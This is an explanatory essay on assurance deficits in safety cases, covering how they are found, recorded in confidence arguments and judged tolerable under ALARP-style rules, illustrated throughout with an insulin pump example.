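# Assurance deficits in safety arguments and how to rank them

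## What is an assurance deficit?

An assurance deficit is a gap in knowledge that prevents full confidence in some part of a safety case. A safety case lays out the reasoning and evidence behind a claim that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Developers of aircraft, railways, cars, medical devices and military equipment write safety cases, usually because a regulator or customer requires them. More recently, researchers have proposed them for AI models. Every safety case has gaps, and before engineers can decide which to close, they need to distinguish gaps in their knowledge from dangers in the system itself.

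### The parts of a safety case

British defence contractors work to the definition of a safety case in the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2007), also known as Defence Standard 00-56 Issue 4. The case must be "compelling, comprehensible and valid", and it must show that the system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. It may not hold for a different use or setting. For example, an insulin pump that is safe for a trained patient at home may not be safe on a hospital ward where staff use it in ways the designers didn't plan for.

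A safety case has four main parts. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the risk of electric shock is adequately mitigated". Evidence is something a reader can inspect, such as a test report or a design analysis. The argument is the reasoning that leads from evidence to claims and from smaller claims to larger ones. Context is the information that specifies what a claim means and where it applies, such as definitions, intended users and a list of known hazards.

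*A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) presents the safety argument for the insulin pump as a tree with its root at the top. The top box holds the main claim, that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. A label below it gives the strategy, which is to argue over each credible hazard in turn. Under the label, five boxes each hold a claim that the pump's designers have adequately mitigated one risk: low blood sugar, high blood sugar, electric shock, infection or allergic reaction. Four notes at the side give context: the design documents, the hazard list, a description of the patients and their surroundings, and definitions of "adequately safe" and "routine use". The claim about low blood sugar then splits into three claims about excess insulin, one for each way the pump can deliver it. The splitting continues until each claim is small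 enough for a single report to support, and those reports sit at the bottom of the tree.

Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, describes much the same structure for assurance cases, the broader category that includes safety cases. He adds that the diagram need not be a true tree, because one item of evidence can support several steps of the argument.

### Why true premises still leave doubt

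In a deductive argument, true premises prove the conclusion. Safety cases contain some deductive steps, but Hawkins and colleagues observe that inductive ones typically dominate. In an inductive step, premises that are probably true make the conclusion only probably true.

The top step of the pump argument is inductive, because even if all five claims about hazards are true, the pump could still injure someone through a sixth hazard that nobody listed. Adding the premise "the list of hazards is complete" brings the step much closer to a deduction. But somebody must then show that the list is complete, and no finite search can establish that for certain. According to Rushby, the basic difficulty is that engineers have finite resources for exploring everything the system might encounter and everything that could go wrong, so they cannot offer an absolute guarantee.

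The problem is worse for software. Habli, Hawkins and Kelly note that it is widely accepted that statistical testing and operating experience can demonstrate software failure rates only up to a point. Many standards therefore rely on the quality of the development process instead, which they see as leaving a "large inductive gap". The gap is large because a careful team following a good process can still ship a dangerous bug.

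Doubt also enters at the bottom of the tree, where evidence meets claim. Hawkins and colleagues list six ways in which software testing may fail to support the claim for which a safety case cites it. The pump illustrates each of them:

- The test cases do not fully capture the safety requirements. Nobody wrote a test for a patient who requests two doses in quick succession.
- The tests cover only part of the code or of its possible inputs.
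- The test oracle, meaning whatever decides if an output is correct, is itself wrong, and it passes a dose that it should reject.
- The testers do not follow the procedure faithfully.
- The testers run a different version of the software from the one in the pump.
- Something corrupts the results between collection and analysis.

The first two failings can occur even in a test campaign carried out perfectly and reported honestly, because the results are sound but bear on too little. The other four mean that the results are not what they appear to be. More testing of the same kind may help with coverage, but it won't fix a faulty oracle, which will keep passing the same wrong answers.

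### Assurance and its deficits

*An Overview of the SoBP for Software* (Menon, Hawkins and colleagues) defines assurance as justifiable confidence in the truth of a claim. "SoBP" stands for Standard of Best Practice. Confidence is justifiable only if there are reasons for it that other people can examine, so an engineer's private certainty is not enough. In 2007 the Ministry of Defence had used "assurance" to mean adequate confidence and evidence, reached through due process, that a system meets its safety requirements. In that sense, a project either has assurance or lacks it. The *Overview* applies the term to individual claims and allows assurance to vary in degree, so an engineer can identify which claims have too little.

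Assurance is distinct from safety. Suppose that two pumps come from the same production line and run identical software, and that engineers have analysed the code of one and never looked at the other. The pumps are equally safe, but there are good grounds for believing this about only one of them.

Menon and colleagues, describing guidance that the University of York issued in 2009, define an assurance deficit as an "uncertainty or lack of information which affects assurance", and say that one exists where a safety case does not provide sufficient assurance. Richard Hawkins and colleagues defined it in 2011 as "any knowledge gap that prohibits perfect (total) confidence". Hawkins and Tim Kelly, of York, contributed to both definitions.

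One difference is the threshold. A well-supported claim has no deficits if a deficit is a shortfall from *sufficient* assurance, but nearly every claim has several if it is a shortfall from *perfect* confidence. The earlier text is inconsistent here, since it also calls deficits almost inevitable and allows any residual uncertainty to count as one. The 2011 wording is more useful because it lets engineers record a gap before anyone has decided whether it is serious, and decide later whether closing it would cost more than it is worth. Under the narrower wording, engineers list a gap only after somebody has judged it too large, so they never list the gaps that people wrongly judged to be small.

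The other difference is between "uncertainty" and "knowledge gap". Suppose a valve sticks at random, once in a million operations, and the manufacturer has measured that rate well. Whether it will stick tomorrow is uncertain, but there is no missing knowledge that anyone could obtain. This is ordinary risk, which the 2011 wording, "knowledge gap", excludes.

Later writers have not settled on one vocabulary. *I came, I saw, I certified* (Sivakumar, Belle and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers use "doubt", "defeater" and "uncertainty" for overlapping ideas, and that nobody has systematically sorted them out. The paper places deficits in claims, rules of inference and evidence. Hawkins and colleagues had treated context as a further place where confidence can fail. In the pump example, a wrong hazard list makes the case fail even if every claim below it is true.

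### Good news or bad news

Hawkins and colleagues describe deficits as "blind spots" in an argument, areas where it has no evidence. Their example is a claim that a piece of software will always return a value, made without a control flow analysis, which examines the paths that execution can take through the code. The analysis might confirm the claim, or it might reveal an infinite loop, which would be counter-evidence. Hawkins and colleagues therefore want engineers to ask how likely it is that the analysis would reveal such a loop.

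Suppose a team is 95% confident that its code has no infinite loop. It plans an analysis that would catch nine loops in ten and never raises a false alarm. The chance that the analysis finds a loop is 0.05 × 0.9, or 4.5%, and finding one would reduce confidence in the claim to zero. In the other 95.5% of cases it finds nothing, and confidence rises to 0.95 / 0.955, or about 99.5%. The average of these two results, weighted by their probabilities, is 95%, the same as before the analysis. The team therefore cannot expect the analysis to raise its confidence on average, but it can expect to be better informed. That is worthwhile because a loop found in analysis can be fixed before it affects a patient.

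Menon and colleagues suggest using similar projects to estimate how serious a deficit may be. If one of them turned up counter-evidence in the same kind of gap in evidence, the damage it did there indicates how serious the deficit may be here. This comparison is useful because people who write safety cases want the system to be safe and tend to assume that any missing evidence would have been favourable. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, identifies this confirmation bias as a weakness of current practice and proposes a method in which developers look for ways the system may be unsafe.

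### How a deficit differs from its neighbours

Safety engineers do not always distinguish "assurance deficit" from several related terms. To distinguish them, we can apply the example of the missing control flow analysis to the insulin pump. Suppose the pump's software calls a routine to calculate each dose, and the safety case claims that the routine always returns a value. If the routine hangs while the motor is running, the pump keeps delivering insulin.

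| Term | Meaning | In the pump |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance deficit | A gap in knowledge that prevents full confidence | Nobody has analysed the routine, so nobody knows if it can loop forever |
| Fault | A defect in the system itself | A loop that never exits when a glucose reading is missing, if the code contains one |
| Hazard | A state of the system that may lead to an accident | The motor runs on with no working dose limit |
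| Defeater | A stated reason to doubt a claim, an inference or evidence | A reviewer writes: "This loop exits only on a valid reading, and sensors drop out" |
| Residual doubt | A doubt that remains after investigation, which people accept with its risk assessed | The analysis clears every loop except one that depends on hardware timing; the team records the doubt and accepts it |
| Residual risk | The likelihood and severity of harm that remain after mitigation | The remaining chance of an overdose, and its gravity, once a separate timer can cut off the motor |

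A deficit and a fault can each exist without the other. Clean code that nobody has checked has a deficit but no fault. If the developers have found the loop and understand exactly when it occurs, there is no deficit about it, even though the fault is still there. A defeater is more specific than a deficit. The reviewer's remark about sensors is a defeater because it is an allegation that investigation can confirm or refute, while "Nobody has analysed this routine" only notes that analysis is missing.

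Different measures reduce residual doubt and residual risk. Fitting the timer makes an overdose less likely even if nobody learns anything more about the loop. Running the analysis changes what the team knows, but the danger to the patient stays the same until somebody acts on the result. Hawkins and colleagues still count a hardware backup among the ways to mitigate a deficit when demonstrating the software's properties is impractical. The backup doesn't resolve the doubt about those properties, but it makes safety depend less on them.

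### Origins in British defence software

The idea of an assurance deficit took shape as regulators changed what they asked of developers. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (Kelly, 2003) described a marked shift in Europe away from compliance with prescriptive codes. Responsibility was moving to developers and operators, who now had to present a reasoned argument that their systems were acceptably safe.

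British defence software went through this change awkwardly. *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55* (2014) reports that the Ministry of Defence declared its 1997 standard for safety-related software, Defence Standard 00-55, obsolete on 29 April 2005. People expected the broader Defence Standard 00-56 to supply the software guidance instead. Issue 4 of 00-56, published in June 2007, required contractors to produce a safety case whose argument was in proportion to the system's risk, its complexity and the unfamiliarity of the circumstances. Menon and colleagues explain that this issue was goal-based, meaning it set out what contractors must achieve but not how. Project teams suffered from the lack of guidance. The Chinook Mark 3 helicopter team, for example, had difficulty determining the safety of the engine control and cockpit display software.

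The ministry asked the Software Systems Engineering Initiative, a research group at York, to fill the gap. The result was the University of York's *Interim Standard of Best Practice on Software*, released on 24 August 2009. Its technical guidance centres on managing assurance deficits.

A prescriptive standard specifies in advance how much evidence is enough. Rushby cites DO-178C, the guidelines for software on commercial aircraft, which set 71 objectives for the most critical software. A developer who meets all 71 can stop without having to say what remains unknown. Without such a list, the developer needs another reason to stop, and the reviewer needs something else to check. A record of deficits, with a justification for each one left open, can serve both purposes. The York group later proposed a separate "confidence argument" to contain this record.

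The older approach had a good record in airliners. In 2015 Rushby wrote that no serious airliner incident had been traced to faulty software, as distinct from faulty requirements given to its developers. He also doubted how far that record would carry over to new kinds of system and new methods of assurance. In defence, the goal-based approach did not fully displace the prescriptive one. Several attempts to provide software guidance under 00-56 did not meet the ministry's needs, the obsolete 00-55 remained among the most downloaded defence standards, and by 2014 the ministry had decided to re-issue it.

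The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), Issue 8 of Standard 00-56, still requires an argument and repeats the 2007 definition of a safety case almost word for word. Where the evidence falls short, contractors must now give a rationale for operating the system anyway and explain how to mitigate the residual risk.

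## How are deficits found and written into the argument?

A deficit has to be found before anyone can justify leaving it open. Engineers notice some by chance, but since 2009 researchers at the University of York have tried to make the search systematic. In their approach, the people writing a safety case question each step of the argument as they build it, then record why the step should be believed and which doubts remain. More recent methods also assign people to attack the argument.

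### Six steps and seven guidewords

Many safety engineers draw their arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a system of labelled boxes and arrows. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) includes a six-step method, devised by Tim Kelly, for building an argument from the top down. The author states a claim, defines its terms, chooses a strategy for supporting it, defines the strategy's terms, and writes the smaller claims that the strategy calls for. The author repeats these steps for each smaller claim until it can be supported directly by citing evidence, which is the sixth step.

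In 2009 the York group combined this method with guidewords from HAZOP (hazard and operability study), a technique from the chemical industry. In a HAZOP, engineers go through a plant pipe by pipe and ask what would happen with no flow, more flow, less flow or reverse flow. The guidewords are crude, but they help a team consider failures it might otherwise miss. The York group asked similar questions about each step of an argument, using "none", "more", "less", "as well as", "part of", "other than" and "reverse". The table applies one guideword to each step of the insulin pump argument.

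| Step | In the pump argument | Guideword | What could be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. State the claim | The pump is adequately safe for routine use | More | The author drops "for routine use", so the claim outruns the evidence |
| 2. Define its terms | The user's guide defines "routine use" | None | Nobody has defined "adequately safe" |
| 3. Choose a strategy | Argue over each credible hazard | Other than | The author argues from the quality of the development process instead |
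| 4. Define the strategy's terms | A log lists the credible hazards | Part of | The log omits allergic reactions |
| 5. Write the smaller claims | One claim for each hazard | As well as | A claim about the engineers' qualifications sits among the claims about hazards |
| 6. Cite evidence | Test reports and design analyses | Reverse | A report records doses above the limit, which counts against the claim |

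"More" and "less" reveal opposite errors in a claim, and the resulting deficits appear in different places. If the author writes only "the pump is adequately safe", the claim covers a patient who dives while wearing the pump, but no test or analysis supporting the claim deals with diving. This leaves a gap between the claim and its support, which the author can close by restoring the words that limited the claim or by gathering more evidence.

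Now suppose the author supports the claim "the pump does not deliver excess insulin" with the claim "the pump does not deliver excess insulin when the patient requests a dose". The smaller claim may be true and have excellent evidence, but it is too weak to support the larger one, because the pump also delivers insulin as a slow background infusion and during priming, when the user prepares the pump. A reviewer who checks each claim only against its own evidence will miss this gap, because it is between the two claims. SCSC gives an extreme example of an overly narrow claim, which is that a system is safe on Tuesdays.

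Evidence needs its own examination. In *A Structured Approach to Selecting and Justifying Software Safety Evidence*, Hawkins and Kelly ask whether this type of evidence can support the claim at all, whether this particular item can, and whether people can trust the item. Testing is the wrong type of evidence for the claim that a program has no bugs because, as the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra observed, it can show that bugs are present but never that they are absent. A code review might be the right type of evidence and still be useless because the reviewers read the wrong version.

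To judge trust, Hawkins and Kelly apply guidewords to the process that produced the evidence. Their worked table covers functional testing, with the people, the tools, the process description and the test cases as inputs. Two of its entries show how a guideword leads to a claim:

- "As well as", applied to people, suggests that the developers also carry out the tests. That lack of independence undermines confidence in the results, so the safety case needs a claim that the two teams are independent.
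- "Other than", applied to test cases, points to a faulty test oracle, so the safety case needs a claim that the test cases define the required output correctly.

### Claim points and confidence arguments

In 2011, Hawkins and colleagues proposed that a safety argument contain only claims about the system and its hazards. Claims about testers and test cases, which do not describe the pump, would go in a separate confidence argument that gives the reasons for believing the safety argument. They argue that when authors mix the two, they add material "just in case", the argument becomes long and rambling, and readers overlook its weak points.

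The two arguments meet at assurance claim points, which authors draw as small black rectangles on the links of the diagram. Each link is an assertion, of one of three kinds:

- An **asserted inference** is the assertion that the smaller claims, if true, are enough to support the larger one. The pump's authors assert that if they have dealt with every credible hazard, the pump is adequately safe.
- An **asserted context** is the assertion that a definition, list or assumption is right for the place where the author uses it. The pump's authors define a "commanded" infusion as one that the patient requests. Some pumps communicate over Bluetooth, and the definition may not settle whether a dose that an attacker triggers counts as commanded.
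- An **asserted solution** is the assertion that an item of evidence is enough to support a claim.

Whoever writes the argument must show that its context and evidence are both trustworthy, meaning free from flaws, and appropriate, meaning fit for this particular use. A hazard list compiled carefully for last year's pump is trustworthy, but it may be inappropriate for this year's.

Each claim point then gets a three-part confidence argument that there are grounds for believing the assertion, that its deficits have been identified, and that the remaining deficits are acceptable. The grounds usually concern how people did the work, such as how they planned the tests or controlled versions of the software. Each remaining deficit gets its own argument for why it is acceptable.

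For each deficit, the pattern requires at least one of two arguments. The first is that significant counter-evidence is unlikely to exist, so closing the gap would probably reveal nothing bad. The second is that the safety argument is insensitive to the gap, because other arguments and evidence in the case would hold up even if counter-evidence were found. People reason about everyday risks in a similar way, tolerating a harm because it is improbable or because it is minor.

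The pattern doesn't specify how unlikely an error must be or how insensitive the argument must be to it, and the two are hard to judge separately. If an error in the hazard list would invalidate the whole safety case, that error has to be very unlikely. Hawkins and colleagues add that the effort spent on a deficit should reflect its risk.

### Two deficits in the pump's design document

The pump's safety argument relies on a design document to define "the pump". If the document and the pump differ, the argument may describe a device nobody uses. Hawkins and colleagues work through two deficits in this piece of context.

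One assurance deficit is that a commercial word processor may have corrupted the document. The claimed absence of field reports of deficiencies in the word processor is meant to show that counter-evidence is unlikely. Testing and analysis of the pump as built are meant to show that the argument is insensitive to the deficit, because they would reveal a defect in the document.

The absence of reports is weak support. Taken literally, the claim is false, since every widely used word processor has known bugs. The argument requires a narrower claim, that nobody has reported the program silently changing text or numbers. Even that would be weak evidence, because people rarely notice a silent change and so rarely report one.

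The appeal to testing is stronger, but it depends on when the document is corrupted. Suppose a lost decimal point turns a maximum dose of 2.5 units into 25. If this happens after the engineers built the pump, testers who compare the pump with the document will find a mismatch. If it happens before, the engineers may build a pump that allows 25 units, and testers who work from the same document will pass it because the two match. Only a test whose expected results come from another source, such as the clinical requirements, would then catch the error.

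The other deficit is that patients may alter their pumps, in which case the document no longer applies. The paper argues that patients are generally considered responsible, that there are no reports of tampering, and that consistency checks inside the pump would very probably detect tampering and raise an alarm.

The lack of reports is strong evidence against tampering only if tampering would probably have been reported. Suppose the manufacturer starts with a 10% suspicion that patients alter these pumps often enough to matter. If there was a 30% chance that such tampering would have been reported by now, the lack of reports lowers the suspicion only to 0.07 / 0.97, or about 7%. If the chance was 95%, the suspicion falls to 0.005 / 0.905, or about 0.6%. The paper doesn't describe any reporting system, and patients who alter a medical device have reasons to keep quiet about it. Even a responsible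 patient may alter a pump to make it work with a better glucose sensor.

The internal checks are a better defence, but a patient who changes the pump's software may also disable them. The phrase "with a high probability" also needs supporting test results, and the example gives none.

SCSC reprinted both sets of justifications unchanged in 2021. In his 2025 version of the pump example, Hawkins replaces the justification about tampering. The developers now claim that nobody can credibly modify the pump once it leaves the factory, and they cite pre-release tests showing that it is tamper-proof. This is better evidence, because somebody has tried to tamper with a pump and failed. But the new claim is also bolder than the original, which was only that the pump would detect tampering. Dijkstra's point about testing applies here, because the tests cover only the kinds of tampering that the testers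 thought of.

### Searching for reasons to disbelieve

In the 2011 paper, the same people wrote both the safety argument and the justifications for believing it, which leaves room for confirmation bias. As a warning, Hawkins cites the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the aircraft's safety case "missed the key dangers" and that the people who wrote it had treated it as paperwork.

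Hawkins proposes that developers challenge their own argument as they build it. After writing each level, they list the significant challenges to it, decide how to answer each one, and carry out those answers before writing the next level. People outside the development team review the result at intervals, and operators watch for new counter-evidence after deployment. A challenge may rebut a claim by giving evidence that it is false, or it may undercut the reasoning without showing that the conclusion is false. In SCSC's example of undercutting, learning that a road is private removes the reason to conclude that a driver doing 80 miles an hour is breaking the speed limit.

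Applied to the top level of the pump argument, the method produces five challenges:

| Challenge | Response |
|---|---|
| The design document may not match the pump as manufactured | A confidence argument about who wrote the document, who reviewed it and how the company manages its documents |
| Someone may modify the pump | A rebuttal, citing the pre-release tests |
| Hospital staff may use the pump in unplanned ways | An operational argument, based on the user manual, staff training and audits of actual use |
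| The hazard log may be incomplete | A confidence argument about how the team looked for hazards, and a process for reporting new ones |
| A report on earlier pumps describes allergic reactions, which the log omits | A change: the team adds the hazard to the log and a new claim to the argument |

The allergic reactions example shows why timing matters. The developers find the omission after writing only one level of the argument, when adding a claim is easy and they can still change the pump's materials. If a reviewer found it after production had started, fixing it would require a redesign.

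Hawkins also wants developers to keep defeated challenges in a view that readers can switch on and off, so that later readers can see which doubts the team considered. His evidence for the method is the simplified pump example, and he leaves testing on larger cases to future work.

Self-criticism has limits, because developers share the assumptions they are supposed to question. SCSC suggests that they play the part of the person who must approve the system and ask what that person would find unconvincing. Outsiders, such as the external experts who reviewed a safety case from Google DeepMind, can do this without playing a role, and they can also bring knowledge of failures in other systems. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes another option, which is to build a counter-case, a full argument that the claim is false. This takes more work than listing objections,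 but the people who build it must look for evidence of danger as hard as the developers look for evidence of safety.

Checklists help reviewers who don't know where to start. With SCSC's list, reviewers check the coverage, independence, definition, directness, relevance and robustness of the support for a claim. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015) describes a map of characteristics that links each type of evidence to generic sources of doubt. If the evidence came from a process, for instance, the reviewer looks at the languages, tools and documents the process used. *Defeater Cards* (2026) offers a form whose questions, from "what" and "why" to "when" and "how", can also help reviewers get started.

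A team also needs a rule for challenges that nobody has settled. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which draws on Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method, uses a strict one. If investigators can neither refute nor sustain a defeater, the claim it targets and every claim above it remain unsupported. SCSC leaves more to expert judgement, including how far a defeat should spread. The strict rule stops authors from quietly ignoring a doubt they can't answer, but it also allows a single unanswerable doubt to block the whole case. Assurance 2.0 therefore lets people openly accept some residual doubts.

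For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 people who had worked on real cases. The interviewees' most common methods were peer review, defeaters and checklists. They preferred qualitative methods to numerical ones, and the barriers they named included extra work and inadequate guidance. The researchers recruited from their own professional networks, so the interviews don't show how common these methods are across industry. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) reports that practitioners often struggle to identify defeaters systematically, and that overlooked implicit assumptions lead to false confidence.

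### Can a team know that it has found them all?

Every confidence argument includes a claim that its authors have identified the deficits, but no method can show that the list is complete. SCSC concedes that the search for counter-evidence is open-ended, because a reviewer needs extensive knowledge of the field to notice what an argument leaves out. It adds that somebody can in theory always find a new way to undercut an inductive step. Guidewords produce variations on what the author has written, so they cannot supply a fact that nobody using them knows. Sivakumar and colleagues warn that existing techniques may miss whole categories of deficit.

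An incomplete list can also make a weak team look good. Diemert and colleagues describe a confidence measure that counts how many of the defeaters in an argument its authors have resolved. A team that raises five defeaters and resolves them all gets a perfect score, while a team that raises 40 and resolves 38 scores lower, though it has probably learned far more about its system.

The best reply is to stop claiming that the list is complete. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), the manifesto for Bloomfield and Rushby's method, calls for a search thorough enough to persuade stakeholders that no defeater will overturn the case, and for a record of the defeaters and how they were handled. An outsider can check who searched, how they searched and what they found, but not whether the list is complete. This standard is only as demanding as the stakeholders, so a regulator who is easy to persuade will accept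 a shallow search.

To estimate how many deficits it has missed, a team could also use a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose two reviewers work separately. One finds 12 deficits, the other finds 10, and six appear on both lists. If their findings are independent and every deficit is equally easy to find, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6, or 20. Together they have found 16, which suggests that about four remain. Real reviewers tend to find the same obvious problems, which makes the estimate too low. Still, a small overlap between two careful reviewers' lists is a clear sign that the search should continue.

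### The problem of bulk

Separate confidence arguments can become very large. The top level of the 2011 pump argument has five claim points, one on an inference and four on pieces of context. The inference needs three supporting claims. Each piece of context needs six, because the argument addresses trustworthiness and appropriateness separately. That makes 27 claims before any deficits are recorded, and the next level, which Hawkins and colleagues leave incomplete, adds another 24. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* warns that the approach may lead to complex confidence cases and favours numerical estimates instead.

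*Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024) goes further and rejects the special confidence argument as unnecessary. It argues that if people have justified confidence in every premise and inference, confidence in the conclusion follows automatically. But somebody still has to write those justifications, and moving them into the main argument brings back the clutter that Hawkins and colleagues wanted to remove. The claim also overlooks how small doubts can accumulate from step to step.

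Hawkins and colleagues report, from preliminary experience, that separation made the core safety argument smaller and clearer. They give no figures, and the argument as a whole may not be smaller. They accept that covering every assertion may be impractical for large systems, and advise starting with the assertions behind the most important reductions in risk.

By 2025 Hawkins had narrowed the requirement, so that developers write a confidence argument only where a challenge calls for one. His new version of the pump's top level has two confidence arguments, on the design document and the hazard log, where the 2011 version had five claim points. The new version is much easier to read, but an assertion nobody thinks to challenge gets no confidence argument, so the case depends more on the quality of the search for deficits.

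## When is it acceptable to leave a deficit open?

Hawkins and colleagues point out that engineers could often keep generating evidence forever, gaining a little more confidence each time. No team can close every deficit, so at some point somebody has to decide that the remaining ones are tolerable. British engineers already make this kind of decision about risk, under a rule called ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), and in 2009 the York group adapted the rule to gaps in knowledge. The adaptation is useful, but it can mislead people because ALARP was designed for measures that reduce a danger, whereas gathering evidence only helps engineers learn about it.

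### The rule for risk

The legal meaning of "reasonably practicable" comes from coal mining. *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a summary of the leading case by the legal charity CASCAIDr, explains that the Coal Mines Act 1911 gave mine owners an absolute duty to secure the roof and sides of every road that miners travelled. An owner who breached the duty could escape civil liability only by proving that avoiding the breach was not reasonably practicable.

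In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), Lord Justice Asquith explained in the Court of Appeal that a mine owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble. Owners are excused only if they show "a gross disproportion between them", with the risk insignificant in relation to the sacrifice.

This differs from an ordinary cost-benefit comparison, in which people adopt a measure only if its benefits exceed its costs. *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, says that under ALARP an employer must adopt the measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. The employer has to justify leaving the measure out, and a precaution that costs twice what it is worth may still be compulsory.

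HSE gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees is obviously grossly disproportionate, while spending £1 million to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously proportionate. But the second example leaves out the probability of the explosion, which also affects whether the spending is proportionate. Suppose preventing a death is worth £2 million. If the explosion has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening over the life of the plant, the precaution is worth £300,000 and costs about three times that. If the chance is one in a million, the precaution is worth £300 and costs more than 3,000 times that.

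There is no formula for when a disproportion becomes gross, but the greater the risk, the more an employer must be prepared to spend beyond the value of the benefit. HSE describes rules of thumb that its nuclear inspectors took from evidence to a 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. For risks to workers, a precaution could cost up to three times its benefit before the disproportion was gross. For risks to the public, the factor was 2 where the risk was low and 10 where it was high.

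The same inquiry led to upper and lower limits on the rule. Its head, Sir Frank Layfield, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on how much risk from nuclear power was tolerable, and HSE responded with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992). It describes three regions of risk. Regulators refuse an "intolerable" risk altogether because the risk is too great or the outcome too unacceptable. A "broadly acceptable" risk is so small that no further precaution is necessary. A "tolerable" risk lies between these two levels and must be as low as reasonably practicable, considering the benefits of accepting it and the cost of reducing it further. HSE expects people to keep a tolerable risk under review and reduce it further if they can.

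HSE says that inspectors usually compare an employer's precautions with recognised good practice, which HSE has settled in discussion with industry, unions and others, so most cases involve no calculation. The harder cases involve new technology or complex situations with no adequate precedent. *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, a guide for inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), reduces the matter to two questions: what more could the operator do to reduce the risk, and why shouldn't the operator do it? ONR ignores whether a particular operator can afford the measure, so a struggling company has to meet the same standard as a rich one.

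### The dispute over "gross"

British lawyers disagree about how far to favour safety over cost. In 2011 Lord Mance, a judge of the UK Supreme Court, called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss" on the words of the statute. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) reported that some people regard this remark as binding and others do not. The review, commissioned by the prime minister, recommended replacing gross disproportion with a test of what is proportionate, taking into account the hazard, its likelihood, the possible harm, the cost, and whether a precaution might prevent a desirable activity from going ahead.

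Fingleton's examples show what can go wrong when regulators and companies push too hard for safety. During the British assessment of one reactor design, the developers added expensive air filters that reduced emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. The legal test of gross disproportion probably wouldn't require a precaution with almost no benefit, so the fault may lie in how people applied the test rather than in its strictness. Fingleton found that companies often add precautions because they expect arguing with the regulator to be more work.

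Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, says the proposed wording is substantively identical to a test that his law firm, Burges Salmon, had submitted to the review. The UK government took a somewhat different approach in *Building our nuclear nation* (March 2026), promising to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation for the nuclear industry, to consult by the summer and to finalise any changes before the end of the year. Ministers said they would keep the three regions and maintain the protection of workers and the public. By June 2025, HSE was separately reviewing its guidelines for inspectors, also without intending to change the principles behind the regions.

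### From risk to confidence

The York group's version of the rule is ACARP, "as confident as reasonably practicable". It sorts deficits by their possible effect on the safety case's claims about risk. The table compares the two schemes, with examples from the insulin pump.

| Class | A risk in this class | A deficit in this class | In the pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intolerable | Regulators refuse it, whatever the benefit | Its possible effect is too serious for anyone to justify leaving it open | Nobody has analysed whether the dosing software can hang, and nothing else would stop the motor |
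| Tolerable | The operator may run it only if it is as low as reasonably practicable | The developers may leave it open only if closing it would cost out of proportion to its effect | The analysis covers every loop except one that depends on hardware timing, and a separate timer can cut off the motor |
| Broadly acceptable | No further precaution is necessary | Its possible effect is negligible | A report on dropping the pump omits the room temperature |

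The main difference in wording is in the middle row. Under ALARP, an operator can refuse a precaution only if its cost is *grossly* disproportionate, but the 2009 wording is only "out of proportion". Read literally, the 2009 wording allows developers to stop gathering evidence as soon as it costs more than it is worth, while ALARP would require them to keep buying physical precautions well past that point.

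There is a good reason to weight the decision in favour of gathering evidence, as well as in favour of adding safety measures. HSE justified public control of industrial risks partly by arguing that the people who bear them have not chosen to. Many gaps in knowledge also create risks for people who have not chosen them. The pump's manufacturer pays for an analysis of the software, but the patient suffers if the manufacturer skips it and the software hangs. A manufacturer who counts only its own costs will do too little analysis, just as it would fit too few alarms.

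The opposite danger is that developers produce documents instead of making the system safer. The UK government complains that nuclear safety cases are "excessively detailed" and function as tools for complying with regulations. A strong presumption in favour of more evidence could make this worse, especially if nobody asks what the evidence is for. The presumption makes sense when it gives extra weight to the patient's possible injury, but not when it favours documents that would not help prevent that injury.

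ACARP also lacks a scale for measuring gaps in knowledge. HSE can compare risks by the annual chance of death, which it puts at about 1 in 1,000 for high-risk groups in industries such as mining and one in a million for a gas fire or explosion at home. Hawkins and colleagues note that confidence can in principle be expressed as the probability that a claim is true, but they choose to use qualitative arguments. The boundary between tolerable and intolerable deficits is therefore a matter of judgement, and two honest assessors may draw it differently.

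Their 2011 rule that the effort *expended* on a deficit should reflect its risk has another problem, because it concerns past effort. A team may have worked for a year on a faulty test oracle without narrowing the gap, when one more day with an independent oracle might close it. Another team may have done no work because no useful test exists. ONR's two questions avoid this mistake because they are about the next step. For a deficit, they become "What more could we find out?" and "Why shouldn't we?"

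### How much uncertainty may remain in critical software?

For the most dangerous software, two of the York researchers dropped the cost test altogether. Hawkins and Kelly, in *A Framework for Determining the Sufficiency of Software Safety Assurance*, set out what suppliers on a large defence project must show at four levels of criticality. Criticality depends on how severe the hazard is and how much the software contributes to it. These are the requirements for showing that software always meets its safety requirements:

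| Criticality | What the supplier must provide | What uncertainty may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Absolute assurance | None |
| High | All reasonably practicable steps | Some, if it is unlikely to lead to a violation |
| Medium | Steps to demonstrate the claim | A violation only in exceptional, defined circumstances |
| Low | Steps to demonstrate the claim | A possible violation, but none expected in normal operation |

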